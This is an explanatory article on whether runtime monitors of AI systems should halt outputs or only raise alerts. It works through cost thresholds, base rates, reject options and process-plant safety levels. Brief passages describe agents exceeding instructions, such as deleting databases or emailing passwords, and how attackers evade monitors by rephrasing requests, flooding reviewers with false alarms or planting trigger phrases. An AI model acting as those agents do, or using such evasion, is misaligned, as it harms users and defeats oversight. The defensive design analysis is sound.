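# When runtime AI monitors should halt outputs and when they should only raise alarms

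## What is the difference between halting and raising an alarm?

A runtime monitor checks an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions while the AI is in use, and flags anything that looks harmful. The operator, meaning the company or team that runs the AI, has to decide beforehand whether a flag triggers a halt or an alert (usually called an alarm in industry). In a halt, software prevents or stops something without waiting for a person. An alert notifies someone while the AI continues. A halt can stop harmless work by mistake, while an alert stops harm only if someone acts on it.

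Computer scientists faced this choice well before chatbots, because they attach monitors to ordinary programs that are too complex to prove correct in advance. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. Some only flag a violation, some let it happen and then limit the damage, and "enforcers" sit between the program and the outside world and suppress a bad action before it happens. A good enforcer must be sound, meaning it always upholds the rule, and transparent, meaning it leaves a well-behaved program alone. Engineers can write the rule for an ordinary program in formal logic, but an AI monitor often has to judge something vaguer, such as whether a chemistry question is dangerous, so it will sometimes miss violations and sometimes block acceptable outputs.

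### From a check to a flag

A chatbot monitor can check the user's message and the model's answer. There is more to check with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a database. Microsoft offers four checkpoints for agents on its Foundry platform: the user's input, the call the agent proposes to make to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. Returned content needs checking because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company checks everything its Fable models take in, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

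Some monitors check what happens inside a model before it answers or acts. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) splits that chain into steps as the model produces it and passes each step, with everything before it, to a second language model that looks for errors. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes probes, which are small classifiers that use the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an output). Before an agent calls a tool, the probes estimate whether it needs one and how risky the call is.

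A monitor may apply a fixed rule. For example, the monitor in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) blocks an agent from making a destructive repair to a computer system unless a person has given approval that is still current. More often the monitor is a classifier that produces a score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes harm probabilities as one means of detecting misuse. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags anything that scores at or above it. A message that scores 0.75 passes if the threshold is 0.8 but is flagged if the threshold is 0.7. Some products use coarser levels. Microsoft's *Content filtering* (2024), a guide to its Azure OpenAI Service, describes a filter that sorts text into safe, low, medium and high severity and lets the customer choose whether filtering begins at low, medium or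 high.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful material, but also more harmless material. Operators sometimes choose to accept this. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the company's classifier blocks because they are close to dangerous ones.

Any check has four possible outcomes. A kitchen smoke alarm that sounds during a fire gives a true flag, and one that sounds over burnt toast gives a false flag. Silence during a fire is a miss, and silence over an ordinary dinner is a correct pass. Suppose a household cooks 1,000 meals, two of which start fires, and the alarm sounds for both fires and for 18 harmless meals. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 18 in 998, or under 2%. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 2 in 20, or 10%. Precision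 is low despite the low false-positive rate because fires are rare.

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a Renault plant that used an AI model to inspect photographs of welds. A monitor raised an alarm when a photograph was too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model to be trusted. An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught between 90% and 100% of the bad photographs, depending on the defect, but between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false (its precision was between 0.68 and 0.79). That may be tolerable when an inspector can look at the weld, but it probably would not be if each alarm stopped the production line.

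### Timing and authority

Two design choices are easy to run together here. Timing is about when the check happens. Authority is about whether a flag stops anything.

A synchronous monitor checks an output before it takes effect, so the AI or its output waits for the result. An asynchronous monitor checks alongside or afterwards, while the AI keeps going. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a filter that can work either way. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the default synchronous mode, in which the filter holds back each piece of a model's answer until the scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, the user sees each piece at once, and if the scan then finds something inappropriate, the filter blocks only the pieces that follow.

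A monitor's authority to act is set separately from its ability to detect. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the same filter can block what it detects, mask it (by replacing a name with a tag, for example), or only report it. AWS suggests using the report-only setting to count false flags before turning on blocking. Similarly, a kitchen smoke alarm could be wired to shut off the gas. The wiring wouldn't make the alarm any better at telling toast from fire, but it would change the consequences of each mistake.

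The two choices combine freely:

| | A flag stops something | A flag only informs |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the effect (synchronous) | The filter withholds the answer and the user never sees it | The filter scans the answer, records the result and delivers the answer anyway |
| Check afterwards (asynchronous) | The agent's first steps stand; the monitor prevents the later ones | A reviewer receives a notice about something that has already happened |

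A monitor that runs late can still have the power to halt. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a current example, an asynchronous check on agents that can stop a conversation but cannot reverse what the agent has already done. If an agent is wrongly deleting five databases one after another and the monitor runs two steps behind, a halt saves three of them. Restoring the other two takes a backup and a separate effort. If the agent had instead been emailing out passwords, no backup could undo the emails already sent. How useful a late halt is therefore depends on how many harmful steps were still to come and whether anyone can reverse the completed ones.

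Whether a halt comes too late also depends on which step causes the harm. The reasoning monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* runs in parallel with the model, so it is always slightly behind the reasoning. But it can interrupt the model before the faulty reasoning reaches the final answer, which is early enough for a user who sees only the answer.

The main reason to check late is that waiting for each check slows the program down. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) arranges monitors of ordinary software on a scale from fully synchronous to fully asynchronous, and monitors with more control over the program generally slow it down more. A synchronous monitor that breaks and never answers also leaves the program frozen. *On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for Actor-based systems* (2015) counts this risk in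 favour of asynchronous monitors. An operator can avoid the freeze by letting work through whenever the check fails, but there is then no protection until the check works again. Microsoft took this approach in its 2024 Azure service, where requests went ahead unfiltered if the filter was down.

A compromise is to make the program wait for the monitor only before actions that could break a rule. Cassar and colleagues use the example of a rule that nobody may make a transaction before logging in. Only a transaction can break that rule, so the program needs to pause only at transactions. The same design suits an agent that reads a hundred files and then deletes one, since it would pause only before the deletion.

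A monitor's authority also depends on what it can physically control. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) bases its analysis on the distinction between actions a monitor can suppress and actions it can only observe. A monitor that receives copies of an agent's logs cannot block anything, however accurate it is, unless somebody connects it to the controls.

### The range of responses

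Between doing nothing and shutting everything down, operators have a fair number of options. In rough order of severity:

1. Log: the monitor records the flag for later study, and nobody receives a notice.
2. Alert: a person or team receives a notice while the AI carries on.
3. Ask for approval: the system holds one action until a person allows or refuses it.
4. Reroute to a weaker model: a less capable model, which could do less damage, answers in place of the one the user chose.
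5. Block one action: the system refuses a single output or tool call before it takes effect, and the rest of the task continues.
6. Pause the task: all work stops until somebody reviews it and lets it resume.
7. End the session: the work stops for good, and the user has to start again.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person can stop or correct a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers study many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. Logs are useful for systemic oversight but do little for real-time oversight.

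The last three responses are clearly halts. Rerouting halts the stronger model, but the user still gets an answer. For example, when a classifier flags a biology question sent to Fable, one of Anthropic's Opus models answers it instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Asking for approval falls in between, because the action stops automatically but a person decides whether it goes ahead.

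The order is only rough because how disruptive a response is depends on the situation. A request for approval can hold up an unattended agent overnight, whereas a blocked agent may find another route within seconds. Operators also use responses in sequence. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks each tool call before it runs and blocks the risky ones, and the agent then looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a user can review a paused chat and continue it if that option is offered, but nobody can resume an ended chat.

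### Three things monitors look for

The flags in these examples concern different problems. Shah and colleagues sort AI risks partly by who intends harm. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and in a mistake, it does not know that its output will cause harm. The line between the last two is hard to apply when deciding what a flag should do, because a monitor that detects an agent about to delete the wrong database usually cannot tell what the agent knew. A more workable division is between misuse by a user, an agent exceeding its instructions, and ordinary task failure, where the AI stays within its instructions but does the job badly.

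People who misuse a model actively try to get past its monitors. Someone who wants help with a weapon will rephrase the request until it passes, and an alert can't take back an answer that person has already read. The victims are usually outsiders, whereas a false block falls on an honest user, who loses an answer or gets a weaker one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, while false blocks would be frustrating. An update in August 2026 cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Misuse monitors can also look beyond one message. *Our commitment to community safety* describes how OpenAI analyses users' content and behaviour for signs of misuse and can revoke access, so an alert that comes too late for one answer may still prevent the next.

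When an agent exceeds its instructions, the person at risk is often the user who gave them, and that user is also the best judge of whether a flag is right. Asking the user for approval therefore makes more sense here than in cases of misuse, where it would be pointless. The harm from a miss depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. On the 0-to-10 severity scale that Anthropic used to grade coding sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A false block wastes working time and may leave a job half done.

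Ordinary task failure is usually the mildest of these problems, so halting prevents the least harm and can easily do more harm than good. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes an agent give up after its second tool error, or when its answer contains a number that none of its tools returned. Giving up more often always means fewer wrong answers, so the fair comparison is with an agent that gives up equally often at random. In a replay of 442 recorded runs, the monitor did worse than this random baseline once the agent had proper descriptions of its tools, because it was discarding good answers. *AgentTether* (2026) takes a gentler approach, though one that would be inappropriate for a suspected bioweapon request. When an agent repeats the same tool call with the same arguments, the monitor adds a correction to the tool's result and lets the agent continue.

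### Trips, spurious trips and demands

Engineers at chemical plants, refineries and power stations have dealt with the same choice for decades and have terms for it. If a boiler's pressure climbs towards the point where the vessel could burst, the safety system has to act, and engineers call this event a demand. If the system cuts off the fuel by itself, the boiler trips. If it cuts off the fuel because a pressure sensor has failed and the boiler was fine, that is a spurious trip. Engineers also grade safety systems by how rarely they fail on demand, using measures called the probability of failure on demand and the safety integrity level.

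These terms carry over fairly well to AI monitors. A demand corresponds to a truly harmful request or action, and a spurious trip corresponds to a false block. Software engineers have borrowed a similar device, the circuit breaker, from electrical wiring. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* describes a medical AI that automatically stops recommending diagnoses if its confidence falls below 85% or its error rate rises above 2%. The institute shares process engineers' usual worry that false positives can do more harm than the failures the breaker is meant to prevent, especially when time is short.

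A monitor in a plant or an AI system can fail to prevent harm because it raises no flag or because nobody acts on its flag in time. A better detector helps with the first problem. For the second, the operator has to look at who receives the alarm, how many other alarms that person received the same day, and how long the AI will keep working before anyone replies.

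## When does a block cost less than an alert?

An operator who can put rough prices on false blocks, unprevented harm and reviewers' time can work out which response is cheaper on average. The calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that a flagged output is harmful. For an average flag, this is the monitor's precision.
- H is the cost of the harm if it happens.
- B is the cost of a false block, such as lost work or a lost customer.
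- R is the cost of a human review.
- q is the chance that an alerted person stops the harm in time.

### The two thresholds

Suppose a monitor flags an output and the operator lets it pass, perhaps logging it. The output does harm with probability p, so the expected cost is pH, where H is the cost of the harm.

If the monitor sends an alert instead, the operator pays R for the review whatever the reviewer finds. The reviewer fails to stop a harmful output with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost of an alert is R + p(1 − q)H.

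A block prevents the harm without needing a reviewer, but the output is harmless with probability 1 − p, and blocking a harmless output has cost B. The expected cost of a block is therefore (1 − p)B.

Blocking therefore beats alerting when (1 − p)B < R + p(1 − q)H. Collecting the terms that contain p gives B − R < p(B + (1 − q)H), or

p > (B − R) / (B + (1 − q)H)

Alerting beats passing when R + p(1 − q)H < pH. Subtracting p(1 − q)H from both sides leaves R < pqH, or

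p > R / (qH)

A review is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs its cost. The blocking threshold falls as the potential harm gets worse and as reviewers get less reliable, because both increase the expected harm from relying on an alert.

An alert can be the cheapest response only if q is greater than R/B + R/H. If a review costs more than a false block, for instance, R/B is above 1, and even a perfect reviewer would not make an alert the cheapest response at any value of p. When an alert is ruled out in this way, the operator has to choose between blocking and passing, and blocking costs less when p > B/(B + H).

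These formulas assume that a block always prevents the harm and that a reviewer never stops harmless work. Neither assumption is quite true of real systems, but the simple version is easier to try first.

### A worked example

Take an AI service that produces a million outputs a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful outputs and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day it flags 9 harmful outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones, so p is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. Say that a false block costs $20, a review costs $5, and reviewers stop half the harms they hear about. The expected cost per flag is then:

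| Cost of harm (H) | Chance a reviewer stops it (q) | Let it pass | Alert | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.5 | $89.20 | $49.60 | $19.82 | Block |
| $2,000 | 0.5 | $17.84 | $13.92 | $19.82 | Alert |
| $1,000 | 0.5 | $8.92 | $9.46 | $19.82 | Pass, and log |
| $10,000 | 0.95 | $89.20 | $9.46 | $19.82 | Alert |

Blocking costs about $20,000 a day in every row, because the service pays for 1,000 false blocks however bad the harm is. Alerts cost more when the harm is worse. Reviews cost $5,045 a day, and at $10,000 per harm the reviewers' misses add another $45,000, so blocks are cheaper. At $2,000 per harm the misses add only $9,000, and alerts become cheaper than blocks. At $1,000 the reviewers prevent $4,500 of harm a day, which is less than their reviews cost, so the operator would do better just to keep a log.

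At $10,000 per harm, raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 makes alerts cheaper than blocking, because reviewers miss one harm in twenty instead of one in two. Those misses cost $4,500 a day, and the whole alert system costs less than half as much as blocking. At this level of harm, alerts are cheaper once q passes about 0.83.

With q back at 0.5, the operator should log when a harm costs less than about $1,120, alert when it costs between $1,120 and about $3,320, and block when it costs more. Many operators could say which of these ranges a harm falls in, even though few can price it to the nearest dollar.

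These values vary with the kind of monitor. For misuse, q is often close to zero because alerts come too late. At $10,000 per harm and $20 per false block, blocking then beats passing once p exceeds 0.2%. For an agent that exceeds its instructions, q can be high, and B includes the cost of a half-finished job. For ordinary task failure, H may be tiny. If a wrong answer costs the user $20 to fix, the same as a false block, blocking makes sense only when the flag is more likely right than wrong.

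### Why precision collapses when harm is rare

More than 99% of the flags in the example are false, for the same reason that most of the smoke alarm's were: harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, here by about 100,000 to 1. If b is the base rate (the share of all outputs that are harmful), d the share of harmful outputs that the monitor catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

p = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

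When b is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator. People tend to overlook this and judge a test by its accuracy alone, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

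Axelsson then applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The hypothetical site has a few dozen users and one security officer. Its computers write a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in about 10 records each, so 20 records in a million are suspicious. Even if the software catches every intrusion, it must have a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 0.1%, the rate in the worked example, only about 2% are correct. Lowering the detection rate has surprisingly little effect. If the software detects 70% instead of 100%, the share of correct alarms at the 0.001% false-positive rate drops only from 66% to 58%.

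An operator who wants to block should therefore work on false positives first. In the worked example, catching all ten harmful outputs would raise p only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise p to 8.3%, making blocking the cheapest response even at $1,000 per harm.

The problem may get worse over time. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. If an AI service's ordinary traffic doubles while the number of attackers stays the same, its monitor's precision will roughly halve, even though the monitor has not changed.

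Removing false flags can make blocking cheaper than alerting. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be right. A similar cut in the worked example would leave about 525 flags, 9 of them true, and raise p to 1.7%. At $2,000 per harm, blocking would then cost less than alerting.

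Those estimates compare two tools and don't give the precision of either, but early partners reported some absolute figures. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company may have good reasons not to ban someone over a correct flag, and the 72% covers only high-confidence flags. Still, they suggest that an operator can't assume a precision figure from another company's traffic will hold for its own.

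Another way to raise p is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times to address the same dilemma: acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and a monitor flags 90% of attackers' messages and 0.1% of everyone else's. After one flag, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 0.9%. After two in a row, it is about 89% if the errors are independent. They often aren't, since a toxicologist who sets off a chemistry filter once will probably do so again. Waiting also lets the first harmful answer through, so it suits decisions about accounts better than decisions about single dangerous outputs.

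### Signal detection and the reject option

People weighed false alarms against misses long before AI monitors existed. Signal detection theory grew out of mid-twentieth-century work on radar, whose operators had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell signal from noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before raising the alarm. Better equipment improves sensitivity, but the criterion should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common aircraft are.

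The theory measures evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears when there is a signal than when there is none. In the worked example, the monitor flags 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 900. An operator who can only block or pass should block when the ratio exceeds B/H multiplied by the number of harmless outputs for each harmful one. If each harm costs $10,000, this threshold is 20/10,000 × 99,999, or about 200, so the operator should block flagged outputs. If each harm costs $1,000, the threshold rises to about 2,000, and the operator should let them pass.

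Radar operators in this simple version can give only two answers. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), analysed machines that can also decline to decide, which engineers call the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of it. In the simplest case, every error costs E and every rejection costs R. If the machine's best guess has probability w of being correct, guessing costs (1 − w)E on average, and the machine should reject whenever w is below 1 − R/E. With $100 errors and $5 rejections, it should guess only when that probability is at least 95%. A higher threshold produces fewer errors and more rejections. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of diagnosing tumours, where a wrong answer can do serious damage and a reliable one takes an expert.

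An alert resembles a rejection that goes to a fallible expert. If reviewers are perfect (q = 1) and both kinds of error cost E, the two thresholds derived above become R/E and 1 − R/E, which is Chow's rule. In the worked example, the blocking threshold is 0.3% when q is 0.5 and the harm is $10,000. With perfect reviewers, it rises to (20 − 5)/20, or 75%, solely because they stop every harm and H drops out of the formula.

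Chow's machine also stops and waits when it rejects a case, whereas an AI carries on after an alert, so the reject option is closer to asking for approval. Holding the output can raise q a lot, but it delays the work. If it raised q from 0.5 to 0.95 and each delay to harmless work cost $3, a held output in the $10,000 case would cost about $12 on average, compared with about $20 for a block and $50 for an ordinary alert.

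Both theories also suggest that an operator shouldn't treat all flags alike, because p is higher for high scores. Suppose the 1,009 daily flags divide into three bands, and each harm costs $2,000:

| Score | Flags | Harmful | p | Cheapest response | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 5 | 5% | Block | $1,900 |
| Middle | 300 | 3 | 1% | Alert | $4,500 |
| Low | 609 | 1 | 0.16% | Pass, and log | $2,000 |

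Matching the response to each flag's score costs $8,400 a day in total. With the same monitor and reviewers, alerting on every flag would cost about $14,000 and blocking every flag $20,000.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. An AI operator could similarly set one threshold for weapons questions and another for fraud.

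The operator is likely to misestimate p when harm is rare, because there are few real cases to learn from. If the service in the example had 2 harmful outputs a day instead of 10, p would be about 0.18%, and at $10,000 per harm an alert would cost less than a block. Distinguishing 2 harmful outputs in a million from 10 in a million requires carefully checking many outputs, including some that the monitor never flagged.

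### Costs that fall on different people

The formulas add up costs as if one person paid them all. In practice the company pays for reviews, but users and outsiders bear most of the other costs. Suppose a harm costs $10,000 in total but the company expects to pay only a tenth of it, through lawsuits or lost reputation. The company would then set H at $1,000 and find it cheapest to keep a log, even though blocking is cheapest for everyone together.

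The distortion can also favor blocking. If users lose $20 from each false block but the company loses only $2, a block is cheaper for the company than a $5 review, so it has no financial reason to hire reviewers. A regulator or company that takes the cost to everyone seriously would have to include users' losses in the calculation.

A monitor's average detection rate can also hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, examined the test results that OpenAI published with its abuse-image classifier. The main detection signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed images in the first group at about 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the others. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the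 real gap depends on whether the test images are realistic. They also credit OpenAI for publishing the figures, since makers of rival classifiers have released nothing comparable. Choosing between a block and an alert cannot close such a gap, because missed images trigger neither.

### Harms too large or uncertain to price

When H is uncertain, the formulas still work if the operator uses its average value, but the average can be far from the typical case. Suppose 99% of harmful outputs cost $100 each and 1% cost $10 million. The typical harm wouldn't justify even an alert, but the average is about $100,000, which strongly favours blocking and depends almost entirely on a guess about the rare disasters.

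Any finite dollar value for H may seem arbitrary for a catastrophe such as a biological attack, but letting H grow without limit drives the blocking threshold to zero. In the worked example, the monitor misses one harmful output among the roughly 999,000 it leaves unflagged. Once H exceeds about $20 million, blocking even an unflagged output costs less than letting it pass, which means shutting the service down. Anthropic's near-total block on biology questions at Fable 5's launch was a narrower version of such a shutdown.

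A sensible operator might instead cap the chance of catastrophe first, then use the cost formulas to choose among the designs that stay under the cap. This avoids putting a price on mass deaths, though someone still has to choose and defend the cap.

### Blocks that injure, and blocks that fail

Twenty dollars is a plausible cost for a false block that loses a chatbot answer, but not for a false block in every system. Gaube and colleagues discuss an AI tool that looks for acute bleeding in brain scans, whose risks include missed findings and delayed diagnosis. If a monitor wrongly withholds the tool's warning, a patient may wait longer for treatment. Suppose the false block does as much damage as the harm it was meant to prevent, so that B and H are both $10,000. With q at 0.5, the blocking threshold rises from 0.3% to about 67%.

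B also depends on how severe the halt is. Newsroom America reported that ChatGPT now warns people who look for abuse material, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. If a wrongful pause cost an innocent user $200 instead of $20, the threshold at $10,000 per harm would be 3.75%. So one flag can justify blocking an answer without justifying action against the account.

Nor does every block prevent the harm, since users rephrase requests and some halts come late. If a block succeeds with probability s, its expected cost becomes (1 − p)B + p(1 − s)H, and the blocking threshold becomes

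p > (B − R) / (B + (s − q)H)

as long as the denominator is positive. What counts is how much more often a block succeeds than an alerted person does. For the late halt that saved three databases out of five, s is 0.6. With q at 0.5 and $10,000 at stake, the threshold rises to about 1.5%, and an alert becomes the cheaper response in the worked example. If people succeed sufficiently more often than blocks do, the denominator turns negative and blocking is never cheaper than alerting.

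Reviewers' errors in stopping harmless work matter less here. If they stopped one harmless output in ten, the blocking threshold in the $10,000 case would fall only from 0.30% to 0.26%.

### Adversaries and overloaded reviewers

Treating p as a fixed number works for accidents but not for attackers, who respond to what the operator does. Suppose they learn to rephrase their requests until the monitor catches only two of the ten harmful outputs. Then p falls to 0.2%, and at $10,000 per harm the formulas imply that an alert costs less than a block. Switching to alerts could be a mistake, because attackers would no longer need to rephrase and the old requests would return. A low p may be a sign that blocking is deterring people. An operator has to compare what would happen under each policy, but last month's flags only show what happened under one.

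Attackers can also target the people who review alerts. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should break in while a building is in normal use, when guards are used to false alarms and likely to be lax. An attacker could similarly send an AI service thousands of harmless messages that set off the monitor, and hide a real attack among them. Automatic blocking is less vulnerable to this, since it would mostly block the attacker's own messages. But if someone planted trigger phrases in shared files or web pages, the monitor would block other people's agents.

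Even without an attacker, q depends on how many alerts people receive and what they can do about them. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need to understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. A reviewer who opens 90% of alerts in time, recognises 80% of the harms in them and can stop 70% of those has a q of about 0.5. A reviewer who cannot intervene has a q of zero, so the alert costs more than a log entry without preventing anything.

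Limited review capacity can make blocking cheaper than alerting. In the earlier case where H is $10,000 and q is 0.95, blocks cost $20,000 a day and alerts about $9,500, assuming somebody reads all 1,009 alerts. If the team has time for only 500, picked at random, q for an average alert falls to about 0.47 and the daily cost of alerts rises to about $50,000. The team would have to read nearly 880 alerts a day for alerting to remain cheaper than blocking. It would help to read the highest-scoring alerts first, or to block those outputs outright and have people review the middle band.

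Hiring more reviewers adds capacity but doesn't make the alerts more believable. Axelsson thought that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms if about half were false, even with enough time to investigate every one. He extrapolated this from studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security. If he was even roughly right, q = 0.95 is an optimistic assumption for a monitor whose flags are 99% false, and cutting false positives would both raise p and give reviewers a reason to keep checking alerts.

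## How do process plants choose between an automatic trip and an operator alarm?

In the worked example, reviewers stopped half the harms they heard about, so q was 0.5. Process engineers instead estimate the chance that nobody takes the right action when a dangerous event occurs, which they call the probability of failure on demand (PFD). For a well-designed alarm, they usually assume a PFD of about 0.1, which corresponds to a q of about 0.9, but only if the person has enough time to respond. If there is too little time, they install an automatic trip.

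### How a trip works

Engineers call a single automatic protective task a safety instrumented function. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) gives the example of a pressure vessel. Sensors measure the pressure and send their readings to a programmable safety controller, also called a logic solver. If the pressure passes a set limit, the controller closes a shutdown valve. A separate control system normally keeps the pressure steady, and the plant needs the trip only when that system fails to do so.

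The sensor, the controller and the valve can each fail. Valves and their drives are often the least reliable part, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Designers can guard against some failures by using a valve that air pressure holds open against a spring. If the air supply or the signal fails, the spring closes the valve.

Other failures stay hidden until the plant needs the trip. In McMillan and Weiner's *The ins and outs of safety instrumented systems*, the safety consultant Len Laskowski describes a burner whose flame detector had stuck in the "on" position. When the flame went out, the burner didn't trip, so gas built up and exploded. Standards now require operators to check that there is no flame before they start a burner, which would expose a stuck detector.

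Engineers find hidden failures by testing the whole function, from sensor to valve, at regular intervals. Suppose a shutdown valve jams once in 50 years on average and the plant tests it once a year. A jam then goes unnoticed for about six months, so the valve is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1% of the time. Its PFD is 0.01. In general,

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. Testing every two years instead of every year would double the PFD to 0.02.

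### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards, IEC 61508 for safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it:

| Level | PFD, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 1 in a million to below 1 in 100,000 |
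| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to below 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 1 in a billion to below 1 in 100 million |

Laskowski told McMillan and Weiner that SIL 3 is the highest level found in the process industry, and that something like Chernobyl would call for SIL 4.

The level a plant needs depends on how often dangerous events occur and how many accidents the company will tolerate. When demands are rare,

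accident rate = demand rate × PFD

With one demand every ten years and a SIL 1 trip with a PFD of 0.01, the plant can expect one accident in a thousand years. If the company will accept only one in 5,000 years, it needs a trip with a PFD of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. Alternatively, it could keep the SIL 1 trip and improve the ordinary controls until demands came only once every 50 years.

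The formula overstates the accident rate when demands are frequent. Suppose the valve that jams once in 50 years faces 100 demands a year. When it jams, the next demand arrives a few days later, and the resulting accident reveals the jam. The plant therefore has about one accident in 50 years, the same as the rate of jams, but the formula multiplies 100 by 0.01 and gives one a year. The yearly test hardly helps, because a demand nearly always comes first. For such functions, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. One failure in 50 years is about 2.3 in a million hours, or SIL 1.

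HSE puts the boundary between low-demand and high-demand modes at one demand a year. Laskowski warns that a function with one demand in ten years also moves into the high-demand category if its tests are more than five years apart. Process plants mostly have low-demand functions because their ordinary controls handle most disturbances. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that machines are different because the danger is present the whole time someone uses them. An AI service that produces ten harmful outputs a day would also be far into the high-demand range, which is one complication in applying these levels to AI monitors.

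### How much credit an alarm gets

Most plants have several safeguards against a serious accident. Engineers work out their combined effect with layer of protection analysis, which *LOPA*, a paper in the Institution of Chemical Engineers' symposium series, calls arguably the dominant method of risk assessment in the process industry. For the pressure vessel, the analysis could go as follows:

1. The team estimates how often trouble starts. Say the ordinary pressure control fails once in ten years. This is close to the best figure that HSE accepts for a control system without a safety rating, which is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.
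2. The team lists the other safeguards and gives each a PFD. An operator who hears a high-pressure alarm can close the inlet by hand (0.1), and a relief valve can let the excess pressure out (0.01).
3. It multiplies these numbers. Without a trip, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.
4. It compares the result with the company's limit. If the limit is one burst in 200,000 years, the vessel needs a trip that cuts the rate by a factor of 20. That means a PFD of 0.05 or lower, which SIL 1 covers.

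The answer depends heavily on the credit given to the alarm:

| PFD of the alarm response | Bursts without a trip | PFD the trip needs | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 1 in 1,000 years | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 years | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 years | 0.5 | Below SIL 1 |

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with a hundredfold reduction, so the same vessel could need a SIL 2 trip at one company and no SIL-rated trip at another.

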